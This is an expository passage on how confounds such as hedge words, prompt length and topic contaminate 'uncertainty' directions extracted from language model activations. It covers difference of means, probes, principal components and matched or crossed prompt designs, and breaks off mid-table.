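# Confounds in linear directions extracted from language model activations, and how to control for them

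## How a direction is extracted from a model, and what uncertainty can mean

A language model processes text as lists of numbers. Researchers often look for a human concept in those numbers as a direction, a single vector along which the numbers shift when the concept is present. They have proposed directions for truth, refusal, sentiment and, more recently, uncertainty. The usual method compares the numbers for two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without it, but the two sets usually differ in other ways too. A confound is a property that differs between the sets along with the concept, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that such co-occurring factors can contaminate the extracted direction. Confounds are hard to avoid when studying uncertainty, because a writer can hardly make a prompt more uncertain without changing its words.

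### Activations and the last token

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vector at a token's position to compute an update, then adds the update to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one as the next token and repeats the process. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In this model, a prompt of twenty tokens produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

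Attention, an operation inside each layer, moves information between token positions. In models that generate text, a position can receive information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for taking activations at the last token. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also use the last token by default for concepts.

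*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) demonstrates this gathering of information in a Llama model. The researchers gave the model a short list of statements about cities, each marked true or false, ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then swapped in activations, one at a time, from a second run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago" and made the statement true. Some of the swaps that moved the model's answer towards "true" were at the end of the statement, including at its closing punctuation mark. That mark has no truth value of its own, but information about the full statement had collected there. Attention can also carry forward topic, phrasing and length, so the same activation can contain all of these along with the feature a researcher wants.

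### The linear representation hypothesis

Extracting a direction for a feature makes sense only if the model represents the feature as a direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and its strength corresponds to how far an activation lies along that direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) splits this hypothesis into three parts: a simple classifier can recover the concept from activations, moving activations along certain directions changes the output, and each activation is a sum of such directions. One part can hold without the others. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), the formal account by Park and colleagues has one definition connected to classifiers and another connected to interventions.

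Braun distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, on which nearly all are. He considers the strong version almost certainly false for current language models. The counterexamples include small networks in which different distances along an axis represent different classes of thing, whereas the hypothesis predicts that greater distance represents more of the same thing. Considerable evidence supports the weak version, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is linear. In Braun's tests on 36 behaviours, the two sets of activations separated cleanly along the extracted direction for some behaviours and overlapped for others. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that the effects of adding a direction are less clear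 where the geometry is not linear. Nobody has shown in advance that uncertainty is one of the features that models represent linearly.

### Three ways to compute a direction

Take $N$ prompts with the feature and $N$ without it, and record one activation from each at the same layer. Write $h_i^+$ for the activations with the feature and $h_i^-$ for those without. The simplest extractor is the difference of means:

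$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^-$$

If the prompts come in pairs, $v$ equals the average of the differences within pairs. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a unit vector.

A linear probe with a logistic output instead learns to predict which set an activation came from:

$$P(\text{feature} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels, and researchers then take $w$ as the direction.

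The remaining extractor needs pairs. It forms the differences $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, with average $\bar{d}$, and finds the first principal component, the unit vector along which they vary most:

$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(u \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\big)^2$$

A principal component has no preferred sign, so a few labelled examples have to settle which end means "more of the feature".

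All of these methods predate their wide use on large language models, which began in 2023. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) computed principal components of ten difference vectors, such as "she" minus "he", using embeddings that assign each word one fixed vector. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe. Activation Addition, an early method for language models, took the difference between the activations of two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2023) averaged such differences over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce random variation between pairs. Averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share.

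Different extraction methods can give different directions on the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe how a logistic probe can miss the truth direction. Suppose truth shifts activations along $(1, 0)$ in a plane, while an unrelated feature spreads them widely along $(1, 1)$, equally for true and false statements. The difference of means points along $(1, 0)$, since the unrelated spread averages out. A probe trained to separate the two groups by the widest margin points along $(1, -1)$, at 45 degrees to the truth direction, because the unrelated feature interferes least there. The probe classifies statements better than the difference of means does, but its direction is a worse estimate of how the model represents truth.

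Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out a different weakness of the principal component. It follows whatever varies most among the differences, which need not be the shift from one set to the other. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance and the component would be undefined. Their argument assumes that all the differences run from negative to positive. When Zou and colleagues extract what they call functions, such as honesty, they flip the sign of every other difference, which turns a shift common to all pairs into variance that the component can pick up.

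Im and Li also prove that, of all single vectors, the difference of means moves negative activations closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared error. In their tests on a Llama chat model, it gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours. On corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, it reached 90%, against 82% for the classifier's vector and 68% for the principal component. These results are a good reason to prefer it for changing behaviour, and most studies of uncertainty do use it. The theorem is weaker evidence about what the vector means, because the vector includes every systematic difference between the two sets of activations, including unwanted ones.

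### Reading and steering

Researchers use a direction in two ways. The first is reading, which means projecting an activation $h$ onto the direction. If the direction is a unit vector $\hat{v}$, the score is the dot product $\hat{v} \cdot h$, and a high score should indicate that the prompt has the feature. These scores are commonly evaluated with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the feature scores above a randomly chosen prompt without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

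Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the feature in the output and a negative $\alpha$ less. Because activations differ in length between layers and models, researchers usually express the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of an activation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) scales its vector to 3% of that length and then multiplies it by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

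Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) give an example of steering in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born and told it to mention any ambiguity in the question. Without steering, the model reported none. After they added a direction for ambiguity, it wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous, since different people have held the title. Across their tests, however, steering had a weak effect on the model's judgements of ambiguity.

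Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, and any direction will resemble something. A random-direction control therefore repeats a test with random vectors of the same size. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used this control when matching four directions for kinds of uncertainty against directions for individual words in the model's vocabulary. The best match for random vectors had a cosine similarity (a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1) of about 0.06, while the extracted directions reached between 0.093 and 0.122. The best-matching words for the extracted directions included "ambiguous" and "controversial", while those for the random vectors were fragments and bits of code. This control rules out chance but not a confound, because a direction for a difference in wording would also beat random vectors.

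### Three things called uncertainty

So far "the feature" has been a placeholder for any property. "Uncertainty" can refer to at least three properties, which call for different prompts and labels, so it matters which one is meant.

Uncertainty can mean expressed doubt, which is the hedging in a prompt or in the model's answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to a claim after hearing the utterance in its context. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". The scale is rough. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

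Uncertainty can also refer to an open question, one whose answer is not determined by the information given. The cause may be ambiguity, a missing fact or a conflict between sources. Braun and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems of each type without using words that express doubt. In one, a morning van and an evening van have different capacities, and "it", which could refer to either van, was loaded to three quarters. In another, nobody recorded one of the charges that make up a bill. In a third, two documents of equal standing give different opening balances for the same account. Even a perfectly informed reader could not answer these problems, so openness is a property of the prompt and does not vary from model to model.

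The last is answer spread, the degree to which a model's own probability is divided among different answers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, define it precisely. Let $m(a)$ be the total probability of all the continuations that amount to answer $a$, however the model words them. The concentration of the answers is then

$$C = \sum_a m(a)^2$$

which is the chance that two independent answers agree. A concentration of 1 means no spread at all. To estimate it, one samples the model repeatedly and counts agreeing pairs. If ten samples give one answer five times, another three times and another twice, 28 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so the estimate is about 0.31. For multiple-choice questions the probabilities of the option labels do the same job without sampling. Ji and colleagues use a related measure, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers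 by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

A short prompt for each shows how they differ. The last column is an expectation that a researcher would have to check on the model being studied.

| Prompt | Words of doubt? | Open question? | Answer spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe it's Paris, I'm not sure. What is the capital of France?" | Yes | No | Small |
| "Of which tribe was this chief?" | No | Yes | Small if the model settles on one chief, otherwise large |
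| "What is the 29th largest city in England?" | No | No | Large if the model lacks the fact |

The question about the chief comes from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which removed the key referent from 142 factual questions and put both versions to five open models. The original question named Geronimo. Without the referent, the models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the prompts, and the error rate among the remaining answers rose from 39% to 52%. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27% of the time on the stripped questions and 22% on the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Models therefore often answer an open question without expressing doubt. The study had no access to the models' probabilities, so it did not measure answer spread.

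Expressed doubt and answer spread also don't always match. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between them on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another. Some of the mismatch is overconfidence, where the model's answers vary across samples but it states each one without hedging. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model replies "I don't know" on every sample. It expresses a lot of doubt with almost no spread, because the samples all agree.

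A question can also be open even when the model's answers show little spread. Nikas and colleagues use the example "Where is the bank?", in which "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A model that always takes the financial reading will answer confidently and consistently, even though the question is ambiguous.

Published "uncertainty directions" accordingly target different things, even though they are extracted with the same method. Nikas and colleagues take the difference of means between ambiguous sentences and rewrites that resolve the ambiguity, so their direction targets openness. Ji and colleagues sort questions by how much the model hedges in its answers and contrast the two ends, which targets expressed doubt. Kumaran and colleagues compare the probability the model put on its best answer with the probability it put on abstaining. They contrast 25 questions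 where the best answer was far more probable with 25 where the margin was small, which comes closest to targeting answer spread. What counts as a confound depends on the target. For example, a hedge in the prompt is a confound for a direction meant to represent openness, but it is part of what a direction for expressed doubt is meant to represent.

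## Why changing a prompt's uncertainty changes its wording, and how that enters the direction

A language model receives only tokens, so two prompts that differ in meaning must differ in at least one token. Pictures allow a cleaner comparison because the background can change while the subject stays the same. To find a direction for the background in photographs of birds, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, placed each of 64 birds on both a land scene and a water scene and averaged the differences in activation. A sentence's uncertainty cannot be changed separately in this way, because it lies in the words or in what they leave out.

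### How English marks uncertainty

For *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), linguists marked every word that signals speculation or negation in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports and biology papers. The signals of speculation include modal verbs such as "may", ordinary verbs such as "suggest", adjectives such as "possible", adverbs such as "probably", the conjunction "or", and whole phrases such as "raises the question of". Conditionals and numerical ranges can also express uncertainty. The table applies seven devices to the sentence "The train leaves at noon."

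| Device | Example | Vocabulary and syntax | Words added | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | I think the train leaves at noon. | Adds a speaker; the original sentence becomes a subordinate clause | 2 | Same |
| Modal verb | The train may leave at noon. | Adds "may"; "leaves" becomes "leave" | 1 | Same |
| Conditional | If it is a weekday, the train leaves at noon. | Adds a clause and a new topic | 5 | Same |
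| Disjunction | The train leaves at noon or at one. | Adds "or" and a rival answer | 3 | New last word |
| Range | The train leaves between noon and one. | Replaces "at"; adds a second time | 2 | New last word |
| Negation | It is not certain that the train leaves at noon. | Adds "not" and also the word "certain"; subordinate clause | 5 | Same |
| Question | Does the train leave at noon? | Adds "does"; changes the word order | 1 | Question mark |

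The last column matters because researchers usually record the activation at the last token. A question ends in a different token from a statement, so their activations differ even before the first layer. The disjunction and the range keep the same full stop but change the word just before it. The other devices affect the activation at the last token only through attention.

Counting hedge words is a poor check on whether two sets of prompts match. As Vincze and colleagues point out, "appear" signals doubt in some sentences, but not in one about larvae that appear two days late. "Not always" often just means "sometimes". Hedges also differ in how much of a sentence they cover. "Possible" before a noun covers only that noun phrase, while "may" covers the rest of its clause. Questions inherently suggest uncertainty, even when they contain no speculative word.

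Editing only the uncertain words in a prompt is hard. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) uses written descriptions of planning problems that contain deliberate errors phrased in uncertain language. Its protocol instructs a language model to reword, remove or move the uncertain language without changing any fact. The model must first check whether the errors can be separated from their uncertain wording, and even if they can, it may have to make small grammatical edits.

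The wording used to express uncertainty affects where a prompt's activation lies. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) studied a plane in which the activations for the seven weekdays form a ring. Its prompts expressed a graded preference between two days through either/or phrasing, certainty words, frequency words, odds or percentages. As the stated uncertainty rose, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring. Activations for prompts with odds or percentages also lay nearer the centre than those for verbal prompts, so switching from words to numbers moved an activation in much the same way as raising the uncertainty did. Some of the shift from switching to numbers may reflect a real difference in uncertainty, since "probably" and a given percentage need not express the same degree of doubt.

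Words that express doubt also have associations from the training text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions of certainty or uncertainty to trivia questions and measured how often GPT-3 answered correctly. Accuracy averaged 47% with expressions of uncertainty such as "I think it's" and 40% with expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's". On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" lowered accuracy to 14%, while many other expressions gave perfect scores.

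To explain this, Zhou and colleagues searched a popular training dataset for posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Phrases of certainty occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers, while phrases of uncertainty occurred 222 times in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering politely write "I think this should work". This explanation rests on correlational evidence, but if it is right, a direction extracted by contrasting hedged prompts with confident ones would partly separate answers from questions. Hedges also spread the model's probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives to its top prediction, so they may affect the spread of its answers as well as the doubt expressed.

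### Properties of meaning that travel with uncertainty

Removing every hedge would still leave differences in meaning. Braun and colleagues kept words of doubt out of their prompts, yet their direction for missing information promoted the words "cannot" and "unable". Missing information comes with an inability to answer; for example, nobody can work out the total of a bill if one of the charges was not recorded. The direction for general uncertainty promoted "dubious", "suspicious" and "questionable", which express distrust as well as doubt.

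Difficulty also tends to change with uncertainty. Questions on which a model's answers vary widely tend to concern obscure things, such as the 29th largest city in England, and obscure things have rarer names. Implausible claims also invite doubt, even when the writer states them flatly. Prompt length changes too, since adding a hedge makes a prompt longer and deleting the detail that would settle a question makes it shorter. In the model's output, wrong answers are often longer than right ones. Many uncertainty scores partly track answer length, so Braun and colleagues also report results that control for it.

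If a direction is meant to represent missing information, being unable to answer is arguably a consequence of that missing information, while a suspicious tone is a confound.

### How a confound enters the difference of means

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction. Let $e_u$ be the unit direction for uncertainty and $u_i$ its strength in prompt $i$. Let $e_k$ be the unit direction for confound $k$ and $c_{ik}$ its strength. Then

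$$h_i = b + u_i\,e_u + \sum_k c_{ik}\,e_k + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is common to all prompts and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, meaning whatever is peculiar to one prompt. Now average over the uncertain prompts, average over the others, and subtract. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two averages gives

$$v = \Delta u\,e_u + \sum_k \Delta c_k\,e_k + (\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-})$$

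The common part $b$ cancels, leaving the target's direction plus the direction of every confound, weighted by how much that confound differs between the two sets. A property that is equally common in both sets also cancels, so hedges don't affect the difference of means if they appear in every prompt or in half of each set. Fel and colleagues use a model of the same form to show that the difference of means recovers a concept's direction, but their proof assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the activation. Their bird pictures came close to meeting that condition, but ordinary uncertain and certain prompts do not.

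A small example shows the size of the effect. Use three perpendicular unit directions, for uncertainty, hedge words and length. Uncertainty differs by 1 between the sets. A hedge adds 2 along its direction and occurs in 90% of the uncertain prompts and 10% of the certain ones, which makes an average difference of $2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 1.6$. The uncertain prompts are also longer, which adds 0.6. Ignoring noise, the result is

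$$v = (1,\ 1.6,\ 0.6), \qquad \cos(v, e_u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2.56 + 0.36}} \approx 0.51$$

If the researcher balances the hedges, the vector becomes $(1, 0, 0.6)$ and the cosine rises to 0.86. Balancing length as well would raise it to 1.

The extracted direction's cosine of 0.51 would easily pass a random-direction control, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Without noise, the direction would also classify its own prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, because the hedges line up so closely with the label. The error appears on prompts where hedging and uncertainty don't match. Leaving length aside, the direction wrongly ranks a certain prompt with a hedge, which scores 1.62, above an uncertain prompt with no hedge, which scores 0.51.

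Real feature directions may not be perpendicular. If the hedge direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the uncertainty direction, the same imbalance would give a cosine of 0.77 between $v$ and the true uncertainty direction. This is higher than in the perpendicular case because the hedges contribute to the agreement. Removing the hedge direction would therefore also remove part of the uncertainty direction.

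Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, with topic as the confound. They sorted instructions into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size for each of ten concepts. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed each concept's vector as its average activation minus the average over all the concepts. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. The cosine between $v$ and the hedge direction in the worked example is similar, at 0.81.

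The skew also lowered the steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following, from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues removed the known topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic component accounts for essentially all of the loss. Similar confounds can arise without being planted. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) extracted differences of means from existing datasets and found a mixture of unrelated topics in most combinations of model and layer.

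The additive model is an approximation, and some evidence suggests it doesn't hold for uncertainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) amplified 20 internal features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it responded to probable and improbable items. Responses to probable items became slightly less certain, and stronger amplification made no further difference, whereas responses to improbable items became more doubtful as amplification increased. Implausibility and uncertainty therefore interact in the model's output. If they also interact in its activations, balancing each one separately would not be enough, and the sets would have to match on the combination of the two.

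### Noise and bias

More prompts reduce noise. With $N$ prompts in each set and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every coordinate, the noise in the difference of means has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$ per coordinate. The confound terms don't depend on $N$, so they are a bias whose expected size stays the same however many prompts the researcher collects.

The table below uses the worked example again, now in a space of 4,096 dimensions with $\sigma = 0.5$, independent across coordinates. The first row uses the original sets, and the second assumes that hedges and length are balanced.

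| Prompts per set | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the true direction, with confounds | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Cosine to the true direction, balanced | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 |

With 50 prompts per set, noise hides the confound, and the two designs look equally bad. The difference appears only in larger samples, where the confounded direction is very stable. If two researchers each collected 50,000 prompts per set in the same confounded way, their vectors would have a cosine of 0.99 with each other but only 0.50 with the true direction. Agreement between repeated extractions shows that noise is small, but the direction may still fail to represent the intended feature.

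*Steering by Influence* (2026) argues for averaging in a related method that uses gradients instead of activations. A direction from a single prompt and completion is noisy and includes lexical features specific to that text, so the method averages over many contrasting examples to isolate what is consistently associated with the concept. For uncertainty, averaging would remove topics such as trains and bank accounts but keep "maybe", because that word is also consistently associated with uncertainty.

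### How the extractors differ

The same confound affects extraction methods differently. The next table compares four of them on the worked example, with unlimited prompts, the same independent noise and pairs formed at random. The linear probe is the Fisher discriminant, which is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within the two sets.

| Extractor | Uncertainty, hedges, length | Cosine to the true direction |
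|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1.6, 0.6) | 0.51 |
| Linear probe | (1, 0.66, 0.6) | 0.75 |
| First principal component of the differences | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| The same, with every other difference reversed | (0.52, 1, 0.31) | 0.45 |

The probe does best here because it reduces the weight of hedges. Since 10% of the uncertain prompts lack a hedge and 10% of the certain prompts have one, hedges are a less reliable clue than their average difference suggests. The probe doesn't reduce the weight of length, which in this example differs in the same way for every prompt. Without the exceptions in hedging, the probe and the difference of means would give the same direction, with a cosine of 0.43.

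Correlated noise can reverse the ranking, as in Marks and Tegmark's example of a probe that misses the truth direction. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of recorded brain activity. The averages for two conditions are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first channel carries the signal. Noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, with twice as much weight on the second channel, because that channel helps cancel the noise in the first. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. But the cosine between its weights and the true direction is only 0.45, whereas the difference of means points exactly along the true direction, $(1, 0)$.

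Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, which extracts a signal from data, and the true direction a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in the data. They warn that surgeons who read a filter as a map of the brain might cut the wrong tissue. To convert a filter $w$ into a pattern $a$, they multiply it by the covariance of the data, $a \propto \Sigma_x w$. This turns $(1, 2)$ back into $(1, 0)$.

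The conversion corrects for correlated noise but does not remove confounds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that when the filter is the Fisher discriminant, the conversion always gives a vector proportional to the difference of means. This restores the full imbalance between the sets. In the worked example, it would turn $(1, 0.66, 0.6)$ back into $(1, 1.6, 0.6)$ and lower the cosine from 0.75 to 0.51.

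Filters and patterns also differ in real language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks to recognise activations that lead a model to the right answer. The probes' weights did not point along the difference between the two classes of activation, so the researchers built their directions from class averages.

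Testing whether a difference of means or a probe's weights match the true direction requires a case where that direction is known. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, created such cases with image classifiers, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions and recording how the activations changed. At every convolutional layer of one network and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the probe's weights were, although the probe separated the images better. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe's weights point along the feature.

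Fel and colleagues place the methods on a single scale. For a unit direction $w$, let $R^2(w)$ be the squared correlation between the score and the label, and $V(w)$ the variance of the activations along $w$. Then maximise

$$R^2(w)\,V(w)^{\gamma}$$

This gives the least-squares probe at $\gamma = 0$ and the difference of means at $\gamma = 1$. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the direction approaches the first principal component of the activations, which ignores the labels. For the bird pictures, the researchers used each direction to train a classifier not to rely on the background. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group of images was just above 60% with the least-squares probe and highest for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. This test favours the difference of means, but the same birds appeared on both backgrounds, so there was little for that direction to confuse with the target.

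Sadeghi and Becker ran a similar comparison on three language models, using a range of directions from a regularised probe to the difference of means. They held the side effects of steering on neutral text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The gap between the two was less clear for a direction meant to represent "unknown", the concept closest to uncertainty. Stronger steering also does not mean a purer direction, since a component for hedge words would help a vector make a model sound unsure.

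Principal components have a more basic problem, which follows from Im and Li's point about variance. Centring the differences removes the difference of means. In the worked example, every pair differs by the same amount in uncertainty, so centring removes uncertainty completely. Only the presence of a hedge still varies between pairs, so the first component points entirely along the hedge direction. Zou and colleagues' sign flips restore the difference of means, but the variation in hedges still pulls the component away from the target.

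*Two bugs in repeng*, by a programmer writing as bamdad, describes this problem in repeng, a software library for steering. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." while the negative prompts varied. At every layer, the component the library extracted was identical to the main direction of variation among the negative prompts alone, so it had almost nothing to do with oceans. The library's directions from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the difference of means. bamdad's report covers only designs with a constant positive prompt, but uncertainty studies could easily use such a design, for instance by comparing one fixed statement of doubt with many confident sentences.

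If a confound correlates closely enough with the labels, changing the extraction method may not help. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures on logical inference. The failures were concentrated in one answer class, so the difference of means mostly captured the difference between the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". A vector from the first principal component had the same problem, and steering with it lowered accuracy on entailment problems to 44.2%. A direction extracted from uncertain and certain prompts carries a similar risk if most of the uncertain prompts call for "I don't know" and the certain ones call for a name or a number.

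## The view that carefully matched prompts isolate the feature

No extraction method can remove a confound that matches the labels closely enough. Many researchers therefore try to control confounds when they write the prompts. They aim for pairs that differ only in the target feature, so that subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which two sets of prompts differ only in the target concept and the difference between their mean activations isolates its direction. It also warns that real sets often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format.

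Supporters of matching argue that it works even when individual pairs are flawed. Flaws specific to one pair average out over many pairs, as do flaws specific to one phrasing when the pairs are phrased in several ways. They also argue that matching removes confounds nobody has thought of, because any property that both prompts have equally cancels out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relies on this reasoning. It extracts a direction for whether a model is being tested from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, and gives this matching as the reason the direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features.

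### Matched pairs

In the additive model, the difference within pair $i$ is

$$h_i^+ - h_i^- = (u_i^+ - u_i^-)\,e_u + \sum_k (c_{ik}^+ - c_{ik}^-)\,e_k + (\varepsilon_i^+ - \varepsilon_i^-)$$

Subtracting the activations of one matched prompt from those of the other cancels any confound that is equally strong in both. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two sets' means, so swapping partners between pairs would not change it. Pairing helps because it forces the researcher to balance the two sets, and because partners share much of their noise.

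Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the noise variance comes from what paired prompts share, such as their topic. Matching then reduces the noise in the difference of means from $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$ per coordinate to $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/N}$. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and no confounds, 50 unmatched prompts per set gave a cosine of 0.15 with the true direction. With $\rho = 0.9$, 50 matched pairs give 0.44, the same as 500 unmatched prompts per set.

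In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that matching greatly increased the similarity between the direction from a single item and the direction from the full set. Noël placed identical task text inside two framings, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. The cosine between the two directions was 0.99 for these prompts, but only 0.14 for another group's prompts for the same concept, whose text varied from item to item.

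The strictest pairs differ in only one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects in sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", so all 100 pairs contrast the same two words. Averaging over the pairs removes the effect of the subject but keeps every difference between "happy" and "sad", including how common each word is. Similarly, if every pair for uncertainty replaced "will" with "may", the resulting vector could represent those two words as much as uncertainty.

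### Several independent wordings

To reduce that risk, researchers can extract a direction from several sets of pairs that express the feature differently. One set might use modal verbs, another numerical ranges and another missing facts. With $W$ wordings, the combined vector is

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} v_w$$

Averaging the direction over $W$ wordings shrinks a confound that occurs in only one of them to $1/W$ of its original size, but doesn't shrink a confound that occurs in all of them.

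Noël measured how much the wording of the prompts affects the direction. Six ways of announcing an evaluation were each paired with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 directions for each of ten small open models. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the ordinary-use framing.

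The choice of framing could reverse a finding. Changing the ordinary-use framing while keeping the evaluation framing fixed moved the correlation between a model's size and its probe score from 0.94 to −0.82 across four models of one family. Noël estimates that the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would reach only 0.02 with unlimited test items but 0.54 with unlimited framings.

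These figures give a rough idea of how many wordings a study needs. If 27% of the variance is common, two directions that share neither framing should have a cosine of about $c = 0.27$. If everything else in them is independent, the average of $W$ such directions has this cosine with their common part:

$$\sqrt{\frac{W c}{1 + (W-1)\,c}}$$

| Independent wordings | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
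| Cosine to the common part | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The common part is not necessarily the target feature, because it also includes any confound that every wording shares. Uncertainty may be more or less sensitive to wording than evaluation awareness is.

The prompts without the feature need varied wording too, since the ordinary-use framing accounted for nearly as much variance as the evaluation framing. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasts with an opposite from contrasts with an absence. For a hedged sentence, the opposite is "I'm certain the train leaves at noon" and the absence is "The train leaves at noon". The two contrasts can give different directions, and only the first involves words of certainty.

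The choice of question can cause more variation than the wording of the prompts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) combined five prompt pairs with 100 questions and analysed the variance of the resulting difference vectors. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variance, the prompt pair for 16%, and their interaction for 42%. A researcher can average over questions, but if the shift points in a different direction for each question, the average will describe most of the shifts poorly.

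### A crossed design

Varying the wording works only if the confounds differ from one wording to the next. A crossed design instead varies a known confound and the target feature separately, and includes every combination of the two. The table below shows this design for missing information and hedge words.

| | Fee given | Fee missing |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | I have asked this before. The ticket costs 12 pounds and the fee is 3 pounds. What is the total? | I have asked this before. The ticket costs 12 pounds and the fee is in pounds. What is the total? |
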